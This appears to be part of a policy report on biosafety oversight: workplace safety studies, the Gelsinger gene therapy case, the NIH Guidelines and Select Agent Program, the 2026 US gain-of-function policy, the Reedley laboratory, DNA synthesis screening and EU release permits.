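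Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, compared injury records from American workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with debt and after sudden losses of cash, and they fell after windfalls. Companies with more injuries were worth substantially less. This suggests that a shortage of money led some firms to cut safety spending that would have paid for itself.

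Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that annual injuries per employee fell by roughly 11% to 15% after private equity buyouts of publicly traded American companies. Injuries fell even though buyouts usually add debt, which might be expected to make workplaces more dangerous. One possible explanation is that a company no longer under quarterly pressure from stock market investors can spend money on improvements that take years to pay off.

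| Change | Who the measured harm affects | How the harm costs the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors sold to competitive firms | Mostly the plant and its workers | Lost output, penalties | No worse, partly better |
| Private equity buys nursing homes | Frail patients | Weakly | More deaths |
| Company runs short of cash | Employees | Lost work, compensation claims | More injuries |
| Private equity buys public companies | Employees | Lost work, compensation claims | Fewer injuries |

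Private equity appears twice in the table with opposite results, so the type of owner can't be the whole explanation. An injured employee misses work and can make a compensation claim, and the employer usually knows about the injury. If a nursing home patient dies a few weeks after going home, the death may cost the owner nothing. The family can rarely tell whether better staffing would have saved the patient, and Medicare often pays most of the bill.

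Reactors are a favorable case partly because safety and profit overlap. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly has no electricity to sell, so an owner who sells at market prices wants to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to close. Government inspectors visit nursing homes too, so inspection alone is not enough. An inspector who visits about once a year will find it harder to notice a thinly staffed night shift than one who works on site.

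Hausman's study measured events that happen fairly often, so it can't show whether the new owners took proper care to prevent a meltdown. Market pressure does least to prevent this kind of harm, which is rare and falls on outsiders.

Four studies can't prove that these differences explain the results, but they give reason to doubt that the profit motive has one fixed effect on safety. They also suggest monitoring developers' finances, because a developer that is running out of money may be more dangerous than a rich one. Cohn and Wardlaw's result fits the NBER finding that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors.

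### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In a well-known biotechnology case, people blamed money for the death of Jesse Gelsinger. He was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999, in a safety trial he had volunteered for at the University of Pennsylvania, doctors infused his liver with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

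The university that ran the trial had financial ties to a company, Genovo. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, and both he and the university owned shares in it. Genovo paid the institute more than $4 million a year and received commercial rights to its discoveries. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's stake was reportedly worth about $13.5 million and the university's about $1.4 million. The consent form disclosed that these financial interests existed, but not how large they were.

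The US Food and Drug Administration found serious failures in how the trial was run. Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before the infusion was above the limit for taking part. Earlier volunteers had suffered serious liver reactions that should have paused the trial, but the researchers had not reported them promptly. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. In 2005 the university paid about $517,000 to settle the government's civil claims, without admitting wrongdoing, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects.

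Several people had a financial reason to keep the trial going, but investigators did not show that it caused any of these failures. Researchers with no shares also want to be first, and they can believe in a treatment so strongly that they explain away warning signs. The team had considered treating dying newborns, but it chose adults with mild disease because a bioethicist advised that the newborns' desperate parents could not give free consent. Profit had nothing to do with that decision. Following the advice put healthier people at risk, including Gelsinger, who had much more to lose than a dying infant.

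## How biotechnology licenses and contains dangerous agents

Some of the rules that covered Jesse Gelsinger's trial grew out of an agreement that biologists made in 1974, years before anyone sold a product of genetic engineering. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether bacteria altered this way could carry drug resistance or cancer-causing genes out of the laboratory.

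### From a voluntary pause to the NIH Guidelines

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would add antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacteria that lacked it. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

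In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions would be physical, such as sealed rooms, and others biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available.

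The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into the NIH Guidelines in June 1976. NIH could enforce them mainly by taking away federal money. *Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that this left them entirely optional at privately funded institutions. The Guidelines did not bind Genentech, which had been founded about two months earlier to make drugs with recombinant DNA. NIH later offered companies a way to comply voluntarily while keeping their trade secrets. Some local governments were stricter. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies.

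Whether an institution must follow the Guidelines still depends on NIH funding. One that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, even in projects that a company pays for. A company that takes no NIH money can ignore them unless a contract, another funder or a local law requires it to comply.

The 1974 pause, which people sometimes cite as proof that a field can restrain itself, is weak evidence about companies. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those depended on the same public funders. The scientists competed to publish first, but they weren't spending investors' money while they waited. The pause on most of the work also lasted only about seven months.

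### How a laboratory gets its biosafety level

The four biosafety levels still follow the principle that precautions should match the risk. The standard American manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first published in the 1980s. It sets out a procedure for a laboratory to work through before anyone opens a vial.

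The staff first assess the agent, including how it infects people, how small a dose is enough, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then assess the work itself, because a method that is safe for one drop of a microbe may be dangerous for ten litres. Needles, infected animals and anything that throws fine droplets into the air add risk. They choose a biosafety level only after both assessments, then apply its practices, equipment and building requirements, with extra precautions if needed. They also check that the workers are trained for the work, and ask a biosafety specialist or committee to review the plan.

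The same microbe can therefore need different biosafety levels. For example, a hospital laboratory can test patients' blood for HIV at BSL-2, but a factory growing the virus in large volumes would need BSL-3.

| Level | Typical agent | Practices and equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Work on an open bench, protective clothing, handwashing | Ordinary room with a door and a sink |
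| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, ventilated cabinet for work that creates airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, equipment for sterilising waste |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | All open handling of the agent inside a cabinet, health monitoring of staff | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, sealed surfaces |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, treatment of all liquid waste |

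The manual is only advice, but other rules make parts of it compulsory. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the most important of these, the Federal Select Agent Program. The program's inspectors use checklists based on the manual and can penalise laboratories that fail them.

### What an Institutional Biosafety Committee reviews

The NIH Guidelines require each institution they cover to set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee with at least five members, including at least two who have no other connection with the institution. A researcher who wants to put new genes into an organism tells the committee where the genes come from, what they do, which organism will carry them and what containment is planned. The committee checks the proposed biosafety level, facilities, procedures and staff training.

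The committee must approve riskier experiments before they start. Some low-risk work can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and the safest kinds are exempt. A few experiments also need NIH's permission. The institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH.

Such a committee knows the building and the people, unlike a distant regulator. But the institution appoints it, and most members may work there, so they have some reason to avoid delaying a colleague's grant or an employer's product. The two outside members are a modest safeguard. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biology societies, reports that NIH was to add another from June 2025 by publishing the membership of every active committee registered with it.

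NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the Guidelines with a single policy for research involving biohazards and invites comments until 19 October. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists two required templates that accompany the draft, one for meeting minutes and one for accident reports. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026.

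### What the Select Agent Program requires

Congress regulated certain pathogens and toxins by law rather than through funding conditions. In the mid-1990s Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a biological repository. Congress responded to cases like his in 1996 by restricting who could acquire such agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it also required registration to possess them.

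The Federal Select Agent Program has run the resulting system since 2003. The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service regulates those that threaten animals or plants. Both agencies regulate some agents, such as the anthrax bacterium. The rules apply to private and public laboratories, regardless of who funds the work. At the end of 2024, about 40 registered entities, or 17%, were companies.

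Regulation starts with a list of several dozen select agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. The most dangerous, which could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage if misused, are classed as Tier 1 and are subject to extra requirements. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture must review the list every two years, and the Department of Agriculture issued an amended version of its part in December 2024, according to Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024).

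A company that wants to work with a listed agent must register, naming the agents, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. It must also appoint a "responsible official" who is accountable for compliance. The registration covers only the agents named in it, so the company must amend it to add another.

The FBI then checks the records of everyone who will have access. Federal law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and immigrants without legal status. Approval lasts three years. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people as barred, about one for every 230 approvals the program granted. The FBI also checks the organisation itself if it is private. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from this check, so in this one respect the program is stricter with companies.

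The company must also write three plans: a security plan for theft and unauthorised access, a biosafety plan for infection and escape, and an incident plan in case either of the other two fails. Inspectors visit to check whether the building and paperwork match the application. The program issues a certificate only if the inspectors are satisfied, and the company may not possess the agent without one.

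Inspectors return for a full review when the registration comes up for renewal, normally every three years. At least once between renewals, they make a shorter visit, often unannounced, to check that the laboratory still follows the rules. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It can suspend or revoke a registration, and the laboratory must then immediately stop using the affected agents.

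Some experiments need separate approval even in a registered laboratory:

- making a select agent resistant to a drug, where the resistance does not arise naturally and could make the disease harder to control;
- making DNA that carries the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, which at present means botulinum toxin;
- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous, or the reverse.

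Finally, anyone who holds a listed agent must report any theft, loss or release immediately. The program's definition of "release" includes exposures inside the room, such as a worker pricking a finger on a contaminated needle, so it is broader than an agent leaving a developer's containment.

A company must pay for the laboratory, the plans and the staff checks before it receives its first vial. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because even a company with too few assets to fear a lawsuit can't obtain anthrax without a licence. However, the licence doesn't give the company a reason to do more than the inspectors require.

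### The program's record

Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that the program has probably made the country safer. They rely on published figures and on interviews with three former CDC officials, all of whom thought that registration worked. The officials are well informed, but they had worked with the program for years, so their approval shouldn't count for too much. Some of the published figures can be updated with newer ones from the program.

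| Measure | Earlier figure | Figure for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered entities | About 300 (2016) | 230 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 10 (2003–2016) | None |
| Requests for restricted experiments | 20, of which 8 refused (2014–2021) | 2, both approved |
| Reports of theft, loss or release | 83 (February 2003–2006) | 282 |

The ten suspensions and revocations in 14 years show that the program is willing to stop a laboratory's work, but at less than one a year, they are too few to show that its inspectors were strict. We can infer even less from the absence of any in 2024, because at the earlier pace about half of all years would have had none.

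The eight refusals, which *Catching bugs* rounds to "~10" in its summary, are better evidence. The program refused these experiments, 40% of the requests that met the definition, because they could have made a human disease harder to control. Without the rule, at least some of the eight would presumably have gone ahead. Nobody knows whether any of them would have caused harm, and the requests came from only about 3% of registered entities.

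The reports of theft, loss and release are easy to misread. HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments, told Congress of 83 in nearly four years, and the program received more than three times as many in 2024 alone. Laboratories have probably not become that much more dangerous. Of the 273 releases in 2024, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that open a patient's sample before they know what it contains. Those laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. None of the 945 fell ill. There were no thefts, and eight of the nine losses came down to poor record keeping. (The laboratory found the missing material in the other case.)

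The program also reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. This claim does not cover workers who fell ill and recovered. One such worker caught brucellosis at Texas A&M University in 2006, and the university did not report it until the following year, after an outside watchdog group asked for its records. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid $1 million to settle the matter. The program acted firmly once it learned of the infection, but it had relied on the laboratory to report it.

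Even a perfect record would provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of an outbreak among the public had been 3% every year, the program would still have had about an even chance of having none from 2003 through 2024. There is also no group of similar American laboratories outside the program to compare with the ones inside it.

In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories that the program oversees. It also found that the program had not identified which activities were riskiest, so its inspections might not focus on them. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its registered laboratories, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had been sending out anthrax samples for about a decade that it wrongly believed were dead. Inspectors can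 more easily verify that a laboratory has a procedure for killing anthrax than that the procedure works.

Inspections also slow or stop when government funding lapses. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 inspection reports in 2025 and found two violations serious enough to need urgent action. That autumn, a funding lapse limited its operations for 43 days.

### Whether the rules hold back defensive research

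The laboratories that study dangerous pathogens also develop vaccines and treatments for them, so a rule that discourages the work could leave people less safe. Two of the three former officials interviewed for *Catching bugs* worried about this. One now holds a senior position at a high-containment laboratory, where a researcher was facing a year's wait for registration. The other knew a professor of infectious diseases who avoided select agents because of the paperwork.

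Some applications take much longer than a year. Two of the 15 that the program considered in 2024 dated from 2019. The program approved one, and the applicant withdrew the other. Applicants could cause such delays themselves, for instance if their buildings aren't ready.

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers who worked with select agents reported that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on required security upgrades. The program was new then, and laboratories were paying many of the costs for the first time. The surveys also left out scientists who had already given up the work. A literature review from 2015, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, found the evidence on innovation contradictory.

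The number of registered entities has fallen from about 300 to 230, but the rules may not be the reason. The three that withdrew in 2024, two of them companies, reported that they no longer needed the agents. That could be the whole explanation, though whether a laboratory thinks it needs an agent may depend on how much trouble the agent is to keep. Withdrawals can also improve safety slightly, as when a laboratory destroys anthrax it had no plans to use.

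Following the rules clearly takes time and money, but nobody has shown that they have prevented a particular vaccine or treatment, which weakens the complaint about them.

### What the list leaves out

The program's main weakness is that it regulates agents by name. The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on the list at the end of 2024, although it had killed millions of people. One of the former officials thought listing it would slow urgent research. Hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus were on the list, as was the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. So the list can include engineered organisms, but only those somebody has already thought of. A company that made a harmless virus dangerous in some new way might not have to register it.

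This matters because the worst biological risks probably come from pathogens that do not exist yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that reformers have proposed that the program assess each project's risk instead of relying on the list. They found that these proposals have made no progress, but could not establish why. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the US government made such a change in July 2026 in its separate policy on gain-of-function research, which gives agents new or stronger properties, but that policy covers federally funded work.

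A list of regulated agents lets a company check quickly whether the law covers it, and an inspector with a checklist needs less expertise than one who has to judge every case afresh. Scientists already understand the danger of anthrax and the precautions it requires, so debating them again for each case would achieve little.

Canada combines the two approaches. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for work with pathogens that can cause human disease and sorts them into risk groups. The Act lists many pathogens by name, but it also covers unlisted ones whose properties fit the definition of one of the more dangerous groups. Work with a newly engineered virus can therefore require a licence from the day the virus is made. Applicants must assess the risks of their research, from planning through to the use of the results, and explain how they will control them. Stricter security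 rules apply to the agents most open to misuse, much as they do in the United States. Like the American program, the law applies regardless of who funds the research.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the Canadian system better at handling uncertain risks, though probably still far from perfect. They base this on the law's design and give no count of accidents avoided or experiments refused under it. Unlike a list, risk assessment requires estimating how dangerous a pathogen would be before anyone has made it. Well-informed experts can disagree widely about this, and the first estimate comes from the laboratory that wants to make the pathogen. If that laboratory belongs to a company with a product in mind, the regulator needs enough expertise to notice when the estimate is too low.

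## Where biotechnology oversight misses private firms

In the United States, most controls on making pathogens more dangerous are conditions of federal research funding, so a company that takes no federal money can fall outside them. The Select Agent Program applies to private firms, but only for the pathogens and toxins on its list. Canada's law, by contrast, covers a newly engineered virus no matter who paid for the work.

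Suppose a start-up funded entirely by investors wants to make an animal virus more transmissible to test a vaccine. If the virus isn't on the Select Agent Program's list, the start-up doesn't have to register with the program, and it needs a biosafety committee's approval only if a contract or local rule requires it. Workplace safety law and the criminal ban on biological weapons still apply, but neither requires the start-up to get approval before the experiment.

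The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens happens in the private sector. Some of those companies hold federal grants, and most research on pathogens doesn't make them more dangerous, so the unregulated share of risky work is probably much smaller, though nobody seems to know by how much. Laboratories report accidents to different agencies depending on the pathogen and the funder, no single body collects the reports, and some accidents never become known outside the building.

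### From bird flu to Executive Order 14292

The argument over gain-of-function research began in 2011 with two NIH-funded projects on how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily from person to person. In 2012 the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could also use to do harm. A 2014 policy also required research institutions to review such work.

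In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that it thought the pause covered. In 2017 the White House and the health department replaced the pause with a framework that let the department fund such work after an extra review. No other agency set up a similar review process.

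Even where federal money gave the government control, people disagreed about what the rules covered. In an NIH-funded study, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied. Some critics thought both should have applied, while others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells.

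A 2024 policy combined the dual-use and gain-of-function rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

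### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
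2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

For the policy to apply, the experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that hospitals can't cope with. The policy therefore depends on judgements of risk rather than a list of agents.

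Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal money, but it must go through several stages of review:

- The lead researcher decides whether the project meets, or might meet, the definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law.
- If the answer is "perhaps", the researcher weighs the risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest.
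- If a federal agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that they do not become dangerous gain-of-function research.
- A single independent third-party review body, serving the whole government, makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days.

The review body is not fully independent of government, because federal agencies set it up and its members include government officials. But the members must have no conflicts of interest, and they don't work for the laboratory that wants the grant. The system starts with researchers assessing their own work, so it is useful that the members can also audit up to a quarter of the cases each year in which researchers answered "no".

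If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the researcher must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Each award must also make compliance a material condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

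These penalties depend on how much federal money an institution receives. In a hypothetical example, a university that gets $400m a year could lose $2bn over five years, a company with a single grant worth $1m a year could lose $5m, and a company with no grants would lose nothing, even if all three were running the same experiment. The threat of lost grants therefore has the same weakness as the threat of damages against a judgment-proof firm, because what the institution can lose is unrelated to the harm it could cause.

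### What the policy asks of privately paid research

The policy's first footnote acknowledges the gap: "Additional statutory action is required" to ensure that all US entities stop doing and funding this research. Until Congress acts, an institution's duties depend on who funds it.

| Situation | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded project | Attestation and review; no dangerous gain-of-function research | Loss of grants, up to five years' ineligibility |
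| Privately paid project at an institution that also receives federal life sciences money | Check the project against the definitions and report it each year if it meets or might meet them | The same, for failing to track or report |
| Project at an institution with no federal funding | None, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight | Possible effect on future federal grants and contracts |

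The middle row lets the government learn about some private work for the first time under this policy. A university that discovers a dangerous experiment funded by a donor must report it but is not clearly required to stop it. The policy only encourages such institutions to plan how to prevent and stop privately funded work of this kind.

For a company with no federal funding, the pressure to follow the advice depends on whether it hopes to sell to the government. The government might refuse a contract to a vaccine start-up that ignores the advice. A company that expects to rely on private investors and customers has much less to fear.

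NIH's proposed replacement for its biosafety Guidelines has the same limit. The draft would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but NIH would still apply the rules only to institutions it supports, as a condition of their awards.

The ban also excludes purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A company can train a model to design biological agents without falling under the policy, which applies once someone proposes to make one of those agents. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

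### The position in December 2026

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, gives agencies 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to publish guidance for institutions. Counting from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. The policy itself also gives each agency 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue its implementation guidance.

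By December 2026 it was unclear whether the government had met either of the deadlines that had passed. Until its own requirements are in place, NIH is keeping on hold the research it has flagged as potentially dangerous. Any delay therefore prolongs the hold at universities that depend on NIH, while a company without federal money can continue such research.

No comparable law for private research appears close to passing. The bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in 2025 proposed to ban or review *federally funded* gain-of-function research. On 17 November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described action on privately funded work as something an interagency working group would explore, and any statute the group recommended would have to pass Congress.

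### Critics and defenders

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him on its three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical research enterprise must monitor its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for reporting them. The second principle is hard to reconcile with rules that only encourage companies without federal funding to take part.

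The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy goes too far. It warns that the broad categories could shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit work that might help prevent or treat disease.

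Scientists who defend gain-of-function research argue that viruses will mutate anyway, and that studying the changes in advance can show which strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Opponents doubt that the research has produced useful treatments. They prefer safer approaches, such as developing vaccines that work against many strains, because one escaped virus could start a pandemic. Accident records are too incomplete to settle the dispute.

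ASM's complaint about breadth has some merit. The list includes changing which species a virus can infect, and vaccine researchers often adapt viruses to grow in laboratory animals. Most such work would fall outside the ban because it couldn't cause serious harm to society, and the policy expressly allows the development of essential medical products. But somebody has to judge whether a project could cause that much harm, and a researcher who could cost their university five years of funding may abandon a harmless project to be safe.

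The ban could also push some experiments towards private funders, whose projects may get no outside review. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, but a policy that restricts only publicly funded research creates the incentive.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory belonging to Prestige Biotech, a private company connected with the sale of COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. Officials found about 1,000 mice and thousands of samples, some labeled with the names of pathogens such as HIV and the malaria parasite.

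City and county officials could act under their public health and building powers. They obtained warrants, had the surviving mice killed, and destroyed the biological material in the summer of 2023. Federal prosecutors later charged the man who ran the business with crimes involving its test kits and his statements to the Food and Drug Administration.

The federal biosafety authorities could do much less. CDC inspectors found no evidence of select agents, so the Select Agent Program had no grounds to close the laboratory. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the case criticised CDC for not testing the samples. No general federal law required the company to register just because it kept ordinary human pathogens, and it had no federal research grant that the government could withdraw.

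Nothing shows that anyone at Reedley was making a pathogen more dangerous, so the case is weak evidence about privately funded gain-of-function research. It is more useful as evidence about detection. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered more recently near Las Vegas. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* states that unlicensed laboratories have operated until somebody uncovered them by accident. If that is how the authorities find them, the small number of known cases is a poor guide to how many exist.

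### Why DNA screening costs the careful firm

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. This gives the supplier a chance to stop a dangerous project before it starts. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and look more closely at anything suspicious before deciding whether to fill the order.

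The benefit of screening DNA orders goes almost entirely to people who never buy DNA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two suppliers each charge $100 for a piece of DNA that costs $90 to make, and only one screens its orders, at a cost of $3 each. The firm that screens earns $7 per order and its rival earns $10. The rival could cut its price to $97, earn the same $7 and take the other firm's customers, who would receive identical DNA. If everyone had to screen, both firms could raise their prices by about $3 without losing business to each other.

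The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes the cost of screening as modest, but reports that some American companies and many foreign ones skip it to save money. It concludes that the market favours firms that don't screen.

The large suppliers started screening anyway. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s, before the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members attest that they comply with a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, following up suspicious orders and keeping records. The group includes major American suppliers and major Chinese ones, such as BGI.

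Mehta and Hopkins attribute the early screening to concern about the danger as well as to reputation and the prospect of regulation. This supports the view that companies can restrain themselves without a law, at least when the cost is modest. But by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened while smaller ones were inconsistent. That is roughly what you'd expect if reputation were a major motive, since a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal than an obscure one. The consortium also can't bind suppliers that don't join.

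Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter calling for screening to be required by law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The manufacturers have a financial interest in a universal rule, since it would remove the advantage of rivals that skip screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a rule could also entrench them, because large companies find compliance easier than small ones do.

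### Which screening rules are mandatory

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national DNA screening policy to replace a 2024 framework, whose standing had been in doubt since Executive Order 14292 called for its revision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers.

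To be eligible, a supplier must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report orders of concern and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by imitating attackers, so certification will no longer depend only on what suppliers report about themselves. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years, much as under the gain-of-function policy.

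| Jurisdiction | Rule | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2026 policy, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Nobody until it becomes law; then every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |

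The European proposal is the broadest of the three and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

The American rule applies widely because about 75% of life sciences research is federally funded, according to an estimate by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The rule doesn't necessarily cover 75% of DNA orders, since pharmaceutical companies and contract research firms are also among the main buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nothing requires a supplier with both kinds of customer to screen its private orders, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. In the invented example, such a supplier would keep its $3 advantage.

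Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend gene synthesis screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would cover every supplier selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the merged bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

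A universal American rule would also affect foreign companies, because they would have to comply to sell to American buyers, who account for perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would still leave a large part of the market. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the largest firms fill a disproportionate share of orders, but many countries have no law requiring suppliers to screen.

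## How an engineered organism gets permission to leave the laboratory

A company that takes no public money can avoid most American controls on making pathogens more dangerous, but it can't avoid the rules on release so easily. Those rules depend on what the company wants to release, so they apply whoever paid for the research. In most cases the company needs a release permit, which regulators grant for a particular product or organism based on evidence of safety.

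### The European procedure

The European Union's release directive applies its step-by-step principle by requiring a company to ask permission at least twice. For example, a seed company that wants to field-test a drought-resistant maize it has engineered applies to the authority of the country where the trial will take place. It submits an environmental risk assessment and a technical dossier that describes the plant, the site, how the two might affect each other, staff training, and plans for monitoring and emergencies.

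The authority consults the public and has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for more information. The company can't start the trial without written consent. Afterwards it must report what the trial showed about risks to health or the environment.

To sell the seed, the company applies again with its trial results, including any from outside the EU. One national authority assesses the application. If the authority rejects it, the company may apply to another country's authority. If the authority is in favour, the other member states and the European Commission have 60 days to object. If none of them objects, the consent covers the whole EU. If an objection remains unresolved, scientific committees advise and the decision moves to the EU level.

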